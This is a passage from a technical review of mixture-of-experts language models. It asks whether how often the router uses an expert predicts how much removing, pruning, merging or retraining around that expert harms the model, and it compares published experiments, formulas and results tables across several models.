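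Even in the last layer, most tokens are hardly affected, with a median rise in loss below 0.02 nats. But at the worst 5% of positions in that layer, loss rises by at least about 2.6 nats, which reduces the correct token's probability to 7% of its earlier value or less. In the other layers, the cutoff for the worst 5% is 0.7 nats or less.

Almost any selection rule can look harmless in an early layer, because there is little damage for a better rule to avoid. If removing seven experts from layer 0 does 0.028 nats of damage, a good and a bad choice of one expert cannot usually differ by much more than that. Choosing by usage, by output length or at random will therefore perform about equally well in a test there. The audit has the same problem, since most of its layers have little variation for a score to predict.

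Engmann and colleagues also attribute the success of existing pruning methods to this redundancy, which they say makes most criteria interchangeable. Results from pruning every layer contradict this. When Cheng and colleagues zeroed half of the experts throughout an instruction-tuned OLMoE, perplexity rose from 10.9 to 799, which is a 4.3-nat increase in loss. Even if losing seven experts raised the loss by 0.083 nats in each of the first 15 layers and by 0.431 in the last, the increases would total only 1.7 nats. Damage that is small in one layer at one position evidently compounds when it occurs in all layers and at all positions. The choice of experts also matters when every layer is pruned, since pruning half of OLMoE's experts by usage left accuracy 7.6 points lower than pruning by output variance.

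### Early layers and late layers in other models

OLMoE's pattern does not hold everywhere, but *EAT* (2026), a method for running fewer experts per token, found the same trend. Layers 0 to 23 needed only 1.3 to 1.5 active experts per token, while layers 24 to 30 needed nearly all of them.

Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, found the opposite in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers of 256 experts. In one region of the model at a time, they masked the 40% of experts with the smallest weights, so that the router could not choose them, and had the model translate 100 programs into another programming language. The number of translations that stayed the same as or close to the intact model's was 64 after masking in the first ten layers and 80 after masking in the last ten. In a later test,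 masking half the experts in only the last five layers preserved 419 of 500 translations. The router's probabilities were close to uniform in the late layers, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that other experts there could replace the masked ones.

*Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of experts per token in Qwen3-30B from eight to three, in each layer separately. The model's predictions changed most when the layer was near the beginning or end of the model, and much less for many middle layers.

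Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers measure the damage. The last layer's output at one token affects only the prediction at that token. An early layer's output also affects later tokens, because attention in the following layers reads it. Engmann and colleagues removed experts at one position and measured the loss at the same position, so they left out harm that only earlier layers can cause. Sharma and colleagues masked experts at every position and judged the whole translation, so their results include the harm to later tokens. This difference would make removing early-layer experts look less harmful in the OLMoE experiment than it is in a pruned model. But it cannot explain *EAT*'s result, so the models probably differ too.

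### Removing each token's first choices

In a 2024 experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to show that splitting experts into smaller ones made them less redundant. They compared a small version of DeepSeekMoE, which had 63 routed experts and one shared expert per layer, with a model that had 16 larger experts per layer and the same loss on a large text collection (1.808). For each token, they blocked a fraction of the experts, starting with those the router ranked highest, and let the router choose from the rest. As they blocked more experts, the loss rose faster in DeepSeekMoE, which suggests that its experts were harder to replace.

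The blocked experts differed from token to token, so this experiment tests the router's preference for a given token rather than how often each expert is used overall. An expert that is the first choice for only a few tokens was blocked on those tokens, while a frequently used expert that usually ranks seventh remained available for most of its tokens. Dropping the lowest-ranked choices did much less harm. With four routed experts per token instead of seven, DeepSeekMoE's loss was comparable to the 1.867 of an ordinary model with 16 experts.

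Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, found a large difference between the first- and second-choice experts in Qwen1.5-MoE. They asked for facts such as the capital of a country and checked whether the correct word was among the model's ten most probable predictions. It was there 85% of the time with the shared part and all four routed experts, 82% with the shared part and only the first choice, and 4% with the shared part and only the second choice. Some of this gap may come from scale, since the second choice has a lower gate weight and the layer therefore adds less to the hidden state. The result also contrasts with the audit, in which the gate weight for each token predicted almost nothing in the same model. Apparently, the remaining experts can compensate when one is removed, but not when most are.

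*MoE Lens* (2026) reports that the hidden state after a DeepSeekMoE layer is nearly the same whether the layer adds the outputs of all six selected experts or only the top one. It also reports that running one expert instead of six raised perplexity moderately. Some of the similarity is expected, because both versions include the hidden state that entered the layer. The moderate rise in perplexity is better evidence that many selections contribute little, even though a usage count gives them the same weight as any other selection.

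### Removing the busiest experts

Chen and colleagues tested heavily used experts more directly. In Qwen3-30B, they listed those that received more than six times the even share of tokens on mathematics problems, which is more than 37.5% of tokens. They removed each one separately while the model answered 1,000 questions from MathQA, and compared the predictions before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

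$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the pruned model's. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

Most of the frequently used experts could each be removed on their own with hardly any change. Three were exceptions, and removing expert 18 in layer 9 had the largest effect, a divergence of about 0.16. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models and on science and programming questions, though for the DeepSeek models they lowered the threshold for frequent use to three times the even share.

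Using the few influential experts more often could also improve the model's results. The intact model failed 24 of 500 competition problems, but it solved five of those 24 when forced to use expert 18 in layer 9 for every token. Forcing it to use the other frequently chosen experts helped little or not at all. Promoting three influential experts whenever they were already near the router's top choices raised the AIME 2024 score from 80.7% to 85.3%, averaged over five runs. The researchers argue that load balancing had kept the router from using these experts as often as it should.

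This is the best direct evidence that frequently used experts can be dispensable, but the test did not compare them with less-used ones. If removing an average expert changes the predictions even less, usage would still be informative about importance. The test also covered only the first token of short answers, and a change too small to matter there might cause errors in a long calculation.

In *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026) removed a group of experts that was somewhat busier than average. They looked for pairs of experts in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that were active at similar stages of a calculation and on similar operations, and blocked the less-used member of each pair. The first 10.2% of experts they blocked handled 12.6% of the traffic, about 1.24 times the even share, yet accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%. When they blocked 19.9% of the experts, which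 handled 23.6% of the traffic, accuracy fell to 75.7%. The remaining experts could replace the first group but not the larger one, and even after the smaller removal the model needed about 15% more tokens per answer. Tsao, Lin and Wang did not block random or little-used experts for comparison.

Other experiments found more damage. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored experts by usage multiplied by a measure of the router's certainty, and called the highest-scoring ones domain experts. They multiplied these experts' router scores by a factor below one, such as 0.8, which makes the router less likely to choose them. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.1% in Mixtral and from 60.8% to 55.6% in DeepSeekMoE. Doing the same to "driver" experts, chosen because disturbing their router scores changed the output most, lowered accuracy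 to 44.1% in Mixtral and 51.5% in DeepSeekMoE. In Mixtral, experts chosen partly by usage were therefore at least as important as those chosen by intervention. But there was no comparison with random experts, so some of the loss could come from disturbing the router, whichever experts were chosen.

Li and colleagues also blocked up to ten experts that they call "high-frequency". The name is misleading because they chose experts by how many of the 100 neurons with the greatest effect on a type of fact each contained, not by how often each was used. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

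| Type of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE: none blocked | 1 blocked | 10 blocked | OLMoE: none blocked | 1 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Capital of a country | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

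Blocking a single expert usually did little, even though the researchers had picked it for its importance. Blocking ten did much more harm, especially in OLMoE. (The paper's abstract mentions a 76% drop in OLMoE, but its detailed results show a drop to 0.76. The largest fall in the table is 46%.)

### Experts active in every domain

An expert that the router uses for every subject might do something that all text requires. Shared experts are the extreme case. When Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert in their small model and ran one more routed expert in its place, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. This increase of 0.6 nats is larger than the increase from removing seven of eight experts from OLMoE's last layer. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen1.5-MoE ran only its one or two highest-ranked routed experts, without the shared part, it never ranked the correct word among its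 top ten. But neither model was trained to work without its shared experts, so these results may not carry over to routed experts that are used frequently.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for routed experts with a similar role. They sorted the MMLU questions into nine domains, recorded the router's probabilities at the last token of each question, and selected experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B, they found one to five such experts in each layer, which together received up to 70% of the router's probability. They call these experts a "standing committee".

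They then suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and tested the model on MMLU.

| Layer with its committee suppressed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 1 | 19% | 46% | 35% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 19 | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The damage is enormous given that only one to four experts are removed from a single layer. If the damage is real, usage is a good guide to importance here, because the experts that receive the most router probability are among the most important in the model. As in OLMoE, the harm is greatest in the last layers.

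These results are open to doubt, though. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not suppress random experts, or equally busy experts outside the committee, for comparison. They also renormalised the remaining router probabilities. Depending on how they did this, they may have raised the surviving experts' gate weights above what the model's own rule would give, and Cheng and colleagues showed experimentally that DeepSeek-V2-Lite is very sensitive to that. The scores for layer 26 are also strange, because only 5% of the model's answers were correct, far fewer than guessing would yield. The model may have produced broken text that was scored as wrong.

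The format of the questions may also partly explain the committees. Exam questions on every subject tend to end the same way, so the router may receive nearly the same last token in each domain. Wang and colleagues repeated the search in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but with mostly different experts. In the 14 layers for which they list both committees, only eight of the 32 experts in the exam committees also appear in the web-text committees.

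## Joint removal, merging and retraining

A frequently used expert may be dispensable only because another expert can process its tokens instead. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, still performed well when Tsao, Lin and Wang blocked a tenth of its experts, but not when they blocked a fifth. Removing experts one at a time cannot reveal such a limit, nor can scoring each expert separately. Other researchers have scored sets of experts together, merged similar experts, or retrained the remaining experts to see whether they could learn to do what the removed experts had done.

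### Scoring pairs of experts

Tseng and colleagues designed their own method, HOPE (higher-order pruning of experts), to choose all of a layer's deletions together. Let P be the set of experts to delete. For each token t, the method takes the deleted experts that the router would have selected, adds up their outputs' weighted lengths, and squares the sum:

$$Z(t) = \Big(\sum_{j \in P,\; t \in X_j} g_j(t)\,\lVert E_j(u_t)\rVert\Big)^2$$

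They prove that the squared error from swapping the deleted experts for their replacements is at most (1 + ρ)² times Z(t), where ρ is the ratio of the longest to the shortest expert output for that token. Because the weighted lengths are added before squaring, deleting two experts that process the same token carries a larger penalty than the two separate deletions combined. If their weighted lengths are 1 and 2, the separate penalties are 1 and 4, but the joint penalty is 9.

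HOPE stores these products for every pair of experts, averaged over the $n_{ij}$ tokens that both experts process:

$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}} \sum_{t \in X_i \cap X_j} g_i(t)\,g_j(t)\,\lVert E_i(u_t)\rVert\,\lVert E_j(u_t)\rVert$$

It then looks for the set P of the required size with the smallest sum of $F_{ij}$ over all i and j in P. The entries $F_{ii}$ rank single experts almost exactly as REAP does (rank correlation 0.988). The other entries increase the sum when P contains experts that work on the same tokens. Suppose experts A, B and C have $F_{ii}$ values of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, A and B have an interaction of 0.9, and the other two pairs have interactions of 0.1. To remove two experts, ranking them separately would select A and B, with a sum of 3.8. HOPE would select C and either A or B, with a sum of 2.4. A standard solver finds an approximate solution in one or two seconds per layer,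 even with 256 experts.

The proof requires dividing every entry by the total number of tokens, which would give more weight to experts and pairs that the router uses often. Tseng and colleagues divide by $n_{ij}$ instead, because they don't want to undervalue pairs that are rarely used together but contribute strongly when they are. HOPE therefore doesn't minimise exactly the quantity in the proof, and it gives a pair that shares ten tokens the same weight as one that shares ten thousand.

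HOPE also doesn't measure whether one expert could replace another. It uses the lengths of the outputs and ignores their directions, so two experts with identical outputs have the same interaction as two with opposite outputs of the same length. In the earlier invented layer, A and B could replace each other, but each token went to only one expert, so every interaction would be zero. HOPE therefore wouldn't account for the 640 nats lost by deleting both.

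Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with usage, EAN, MAN and REAP in 54 combinations of model, calibration text, pruning rate and test. HOPE had the best average rank (2.07 out of 5), and its lead was larger when 40% or 50% of the experts were removed (1.58, against 2.42 for REAP). These are the SWE-Bench Pro scores with half the experts removed:

| Model | Calibrated on | Intact | Usage | EAN | REAP | HOPE |
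|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming exercises | 41.8 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Software repair | 41.8 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming exercises | 50.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Software repair | 50.2 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 50.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Programming exercises | 28.7 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 26.9 | 28.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Software repair | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 28.9 |

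HOPE beats REAP in every row, by 2.8 points on average. Since the two methods differ mainly in the interaction terms, this is good evidence that the effect of deleting an expert depends on which others are deleted. In Qwen3.5-122B, however, EAN beats HOPE with both calibration sets, and even plain usage beats it after calibration on programming exercises. Adding interactions to a score that leaves out usage did not always make up for the omission.

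The advantage is less clear on the other eight tests, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and coding. With half the experts removed, HOPE's average was lower than REAP's in three of six comparisons, including both with GLM-4.5-Air. These averages are also a doubtful measure of ability. The intact Qwen3.5-122B scored 26.7% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, and averaged 39.3% over the eight tests, compared with 43.8% for the version with half its experts removed by HOPE.

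### Keeping experts with different outputs

Two methods that do compare what experts produce come from Wang, Tao and colleagues, who had found that the experts' average outputs occupy far fewer directions than there are experts. The first, PEEP, keeps the set S whose average outputs can best reproduce everyone else's:

$$\min_S \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \,\lVert \bar{E}_i - \Pi_S \bar{E}_i \rVert^2$$

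Here $\Pi_S \bar{E}_i$ is the linear combination of the kept experts' average outputs that is closest to expert i's average output. The method adds experts to the kept set one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the total most. The second method, DCEP, also accounts for how much each expert's output varies. It chooses the kept experts so that each deleted expert is close to at least one of them.

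Both methods can delete a busy expert if the remaining ones cover its output. But the default weight in both is usage frequency, the $f_i$ in the formula, so they penalize a poor match more if the router uses the expert often. Wang, Tao and colleagues tested the methods with and without this weight, so their results allow a comparison of usage alone, overlap alone, and the two together. The table gives averages over all the tests they ran, six for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and eight for Qwen3-30B. The usage and REAP columns average the team's results for the individual tests.

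| Model | Experts kept | Usage alone | REAP | PEEP without usage | PEEP with usage | DCEP without usage | DCEP with usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 75% | 38.4 | 41.3 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 50% | 24.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 72.4 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 41.2 | 56.6 | 46.1 | 57.1 | 51.0 | 58.8 |

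In Qwen3-30B, adding usage to methods that already account for overlap raises scores by 4 to 11 points. With half the experts kept, usage alone scores 41.2% and overlap alone scores 46.1% or 51.0%, depending on the method, but combining usage with either overlap method scores at least 57.1%. Usage therefore seems to carry information about importance in this model, but ranking experts by usage alone wastes it by keeping several heavily used experts that do similar work. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, adding usage raises or lowers the score by at most 0.7 points.

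The averages also hide large differences between tests. After usage-based pruning to half its experts, Qwen3-30B averaged 53.0% in mathematics, compared with 10.9% after random pruning. On general tests, usage-based pruning did worse than random pruning, at 29.4% against 48.2%. The researchers had calibrated on mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and on web text for the general tests. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, pruning by usage did better than REAP in mathematics, at 13.3% against 7.1%.

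But PEEP can overestimate how well the kept experts can replace a removed one, because it allows any combination of their average outputs, including subtraction, whereas the router can only add the outputs of a few experts with positive weights. Two experts can also have the same average output but respond differently to individual tokens. These limitations may partly explain PEEP's small margin over REAP in Qwen3-30B.

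### Merging into the most used experts

If two experts do nearly the same work, one expert that combines their weights might replace both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, M-SMoE, in *Merge, Then Compress*. They call usage a great proxy for importance, and the method relies on it both to choose which experts to merge the others into and to weight the averages. To choose those experts, M-SMoE scales usage within each layer so that the busiest expert scores one, then ranks all the model's experts in a single list. A layer whose experts are used about equally therefore keeps more of them than a layer with a few busy ones.

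Before averaging experts, M-SMoE reorders each expert's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to those of a reference expert. This step is necessary because two experts can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, and averaging their weights position by position would then mix unrelated neurons. Reordering an expert's neurons doesn't change its output as long as the same reordering applies to the weights before and after them.

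Li and colleagues tested this on a Switch model with 32 experts per layer, which they reduced to an average of eight. They left the first mixture-of-experts layer whole. They fine-tuned the full model on each task, compressed it, and fine-tuned it again, partly by training it to imitate the full model's outputs. They trained the pruned models the same way. One pruning method deleted the less-used experts in a single step, and the other dropped them gradually during fine-tuning.

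| Model | Average of eight tasks | COPA | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 32 experts | 77.7 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 65.4 |
| M-SMoE | 77.6 | 68.0 | 75.6 | 65.7 |
| Single-step pruning by usage | 76.5 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 64.8 |
| Gradual pruning | 69.0 | 52.0 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary model without experts | 75.1 | 58.0 | 74.3 | 63.7 |

Merging beats single-step pruning by 1.1 points on average, but more than half of that comes from COPA, a small test of everyday cause and effect. On the other seven tasks, the gap averages about half a point. Deleting three quarters of the experts by usage therefore did very little harm, but the full model is only 2.6 points better than a model without experts, so there was not much to lose. On multiple-choice tasks, many of the experts in the later half of the model were never used. Deleting them cannot do any harm on the same kind of text, so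 usage and causal contribution agree there almost by definition.

Weighting the average by usage also worked better than weighting all experts equally, by 0.5 to 1.1 points on three of the four tasks in this comparison and by four points on COPA. Grouping experts at random instead of by router scores lowered scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points on the same three tasks. *PuzzleMoE* (2025), which merges experts in pairs, also found that random pairs did about as well as pairs chosen by a search. If it hardly matters which experts are merged, good results after merging are weak evidence that those experts were doing the same work.

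HC-SMoE, from *Retraining-free merging of sparse MoE via hierarchical clustering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), merges experts that have similar average outputs. According to Lasby and colleagues, it runs every expert on every calibration token, including tokens the router sent elsewhere, so usage doesn't affect the grouping, only how heavily each expert is weighted in the merge. Without retraining, HC-SMoE did better on multiple-choice tests than pruning by usage, pruning by router scores, and Lu and colleagues' search method.

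### What merging takes away from the router

Lasby and colleagues calculate the error that arises because the router can no longer mix two merged experts differently for each token. For a token that uses experts i or j, let r be expert i's share of their combined gate weight:

$$r = \frac{g_i}{g_i + g_j}$$

Suppose the merged expert's output is $\alpha E_i + (1-\alpha) E_j$ with a fixed α. On each token, the layer's output then moves by $(g_i+g_j)(r-\alpha)(E_i-E_j)$. If α equals the average of r, the mean squared error is approximately a product of three factors:

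$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\big] \cdot \mathrm{Var}(r) \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert E_i - E_j\rVert^2\big]$$

The factors are the scale of the combined gate weight, the variability of the mixing ratio, and the distance between the experts' outputs. In an invented example, the combined gate weight is always 0.4 and the two outputs are always 10 apart. The ratio r is 0.9 on half the tokens and 0.1 on the other half, so its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.16. The error is then 0.4² × 0.16 × 10² = 2.56, and merging changes the output by a distance of 1.6 on every token. If r were 0.9 on all tokens, a merged expert with α = 0.9 would cause no error, however different the two experts were.

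Lasby and colleagues originally presented this as a theorem, but a later version of their paper calls the product an approximation. The approximation requires the three factors to be nearly unrelated across tokens, which is doubtful because the combined gate weight tends to be larger, and r less extreme, when the router selects both experts. The calculation also assumes that averaging two experts' weights averages their outputs, which would be true only if experts were linear functions.

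Even when merging causes some error, pruning can cause more. If the two outputs in the example are equally long and at right angles, each has a length of about 7.1, and zeroing expert j gives a mean squared error of about 3.3, which is larger than the error from merging. Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is better in every case. They expect merging to do worse in models with many small experts, where mixing ratios vary a lot and each deleted expert has a low gate weight.

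In such models, the router usually selects only one member of a pair. An expert in Qwen3-30B shares, on average, only 7 in 127 of its tokens with any given other expert, so r is nearly always 1 or 0. This simplifies the role of usage. Assume that the router never selects i and j together, gives both the same gate weight g, and finds their outputs a distance D apart on every token. The mean squared error over all tokens is

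$$g^2 D^2 \left[ f_i (1-\alpha)^2 + f_j\, \alpha^2 \right]$$

and it is smallest when $\alpha = f_i/(f_i+f_j)$, which is exactly the usage weighting of M-SMoE and HC-SMoE. If expert i handles 9% of tokens and expert j handles 1%, the merged expert is nine tenths expert i. Its error is 0.1gD on expert i's tokens and 0.9gD on expert j's, so expert j has almost disappeared. Merging by usage therefore treats a rare specialist nearly as harshly as pruning by usage does, and it alters the busy expert as well.

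### Multiple choice against generation

Lasby and colleagues compared both merging methods with pruning, without retraining any of the models. The table shows their results with half the experts removed or merged away. The results are from the later version of the paper, whose coding averages are up to four points lower than the earlier version's for the same models.

| Model | Method | Coding | Creative writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
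|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Intact | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | M-SMoE | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Pruning by usage | 45.2 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | REAP | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Intact | 58.0 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | M-SMoE | 28.4 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
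| GLM-4.5-Air | HC-SMoE | 41.9 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 56.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Pruning by usage | 30.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | REAP | 51.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 55.4 |

HC-SMoE has the best multiple-choice average in both models, which agrees with its developers' results. But it scores 10 to 18 points below REAP on coding, and the merged Qwen3-30B can hardly write a story. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an "average" expert is good enough for recognising a right answer but not for producing one. Compared with the pruned model, the merged Qwen3-30B models wrote more repetitive text, and their predictions diverged faster from the intact model's as an answer grew longer.

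M-SMoE and pruning by usage both keep the most used experts, but M-SMoE also adds the weights of the little-used ones to them, which should help if those weights contain anything useful. Including the results with a quarter of the experts removed, pruning by usage did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons in these two models. Merging the little-used experts into the busy ones therefore seems to have done more harm than deleting them, though the comparison isn't perfect because the methods also differ in how many experts they keep in each layer. Lasby and colleagues found that M-SMoE did significantly better at coding in models with a few large experts.

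Merging may have gone wrong by making the experts' outputs more alike. In the late layers of Qwen3-30B, the average outputs of the merged experts were much closer together than those of the originals, while pruning left those of the surviving experts where they had been. HC-SMoE left many experts unmerged and combined the others into a few groups of dozens each, so its successes may owe a good deal to the experts it did not change. Limiting the groups to 32 experts lowered coding scores further, even though *PuzzleMoE* lost less accuracy by merging pairs than by merging larger groups.

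The experts may have substitutes even though merging failed. The weights of experts in the same group were much further apart than those of a model before and after instruction training, and aligning the neurons did not bring them close. Two experts could give similar outputs and still have weights that average badly. Merging also changes both the weights and where the tokens go. In *DPMA* (2026), one setting controls how much of a removed expert's weights the surviving expert receives, and another controls how much of the removed expert's gate weight it receives. An engineer can then send an expert's tokens to a substitute without changing the substitute.

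### Relearning after removal

Retraining introduces a second meaning of "dispensable". Let θ be the model's weights, and let θ′ and $\theta'_{-i}$ be the weights of the intact model and of the model without expert i after both have had the same further training. The loss from removing the expert can then mean either of two differences:

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{now}} = L^{(-i)}(\theta) - L(\theta) \qquad\qquad \Delta L_{\mathrm{relearned}} = L^{(-i)}(\theta'_{-i}) - L(\theta')$$

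The performance lost when an expert is removed without retraining reflects its causal contribution, which the earlier experiments tried to measure. The loss that remains after retraining can be zero even for an expert that the model relies on heavily today, provided that the other experts can learn its function. A pruned model's recovery after retraining therefore doesn't show that the deleted experts were unimportant before.

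*Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the most extreme example of recovery. It fine-tunes a Switch-style model on one task and keeps dropping the experts that the router favours least, until each layer has only one left. According to Lasby and colleagues, this could preserve the model's quality on the task. No routing remains at the end, so the last expert must have learned whatever the others had contributed to the task. When Li and colleagues used the method as a baseline, however, it did worse than an ordinary model without experts, as the earlier table shows. It also did much worse than deleting experts by usage in a single step, so their version may not have been a fair test.

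Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral Instruct with all eight experts per layer and again with only seven. Both versions then solved about 81.5% of GSM8K, differing by less than 0.1 points. The intact model had solved 63.5% before fine-tuning, so training added far more than the eighth expert could have been contributing. However, the test has about 1,300 problems, so a difference of a point or so could be due to chance, and removing one expert in eight is a mild cut.

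Jaiswal and colleagues concluded that removing experts mainly harms a model's ability to follow instructions, and that much of this ability returns after fine-tuning or even when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Examples in the prompt do not change the weights, so the pruned model must still have had much of the knowledge needed for the task and failed because it did not respond in the required way. Some of the drop in benchmark scores after pruning may therefore reflect trouble following instructions rather than lost knowledge.

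The choice of experts still matters after retraining, at least when the retraining is short. In the earlier experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues, pruning Mixtral by activation norm still worked much better than random pruning when each round was followed by brief fine-tuning. Tseng and colleagues trained two pruned versions of Qwen3.5-122B on a billion tokens of the intact model's solutions to programming problems. The version pruned by HOPE was better than the one pruned by REAP both before and after this training, although the margin was smaller afterwards.
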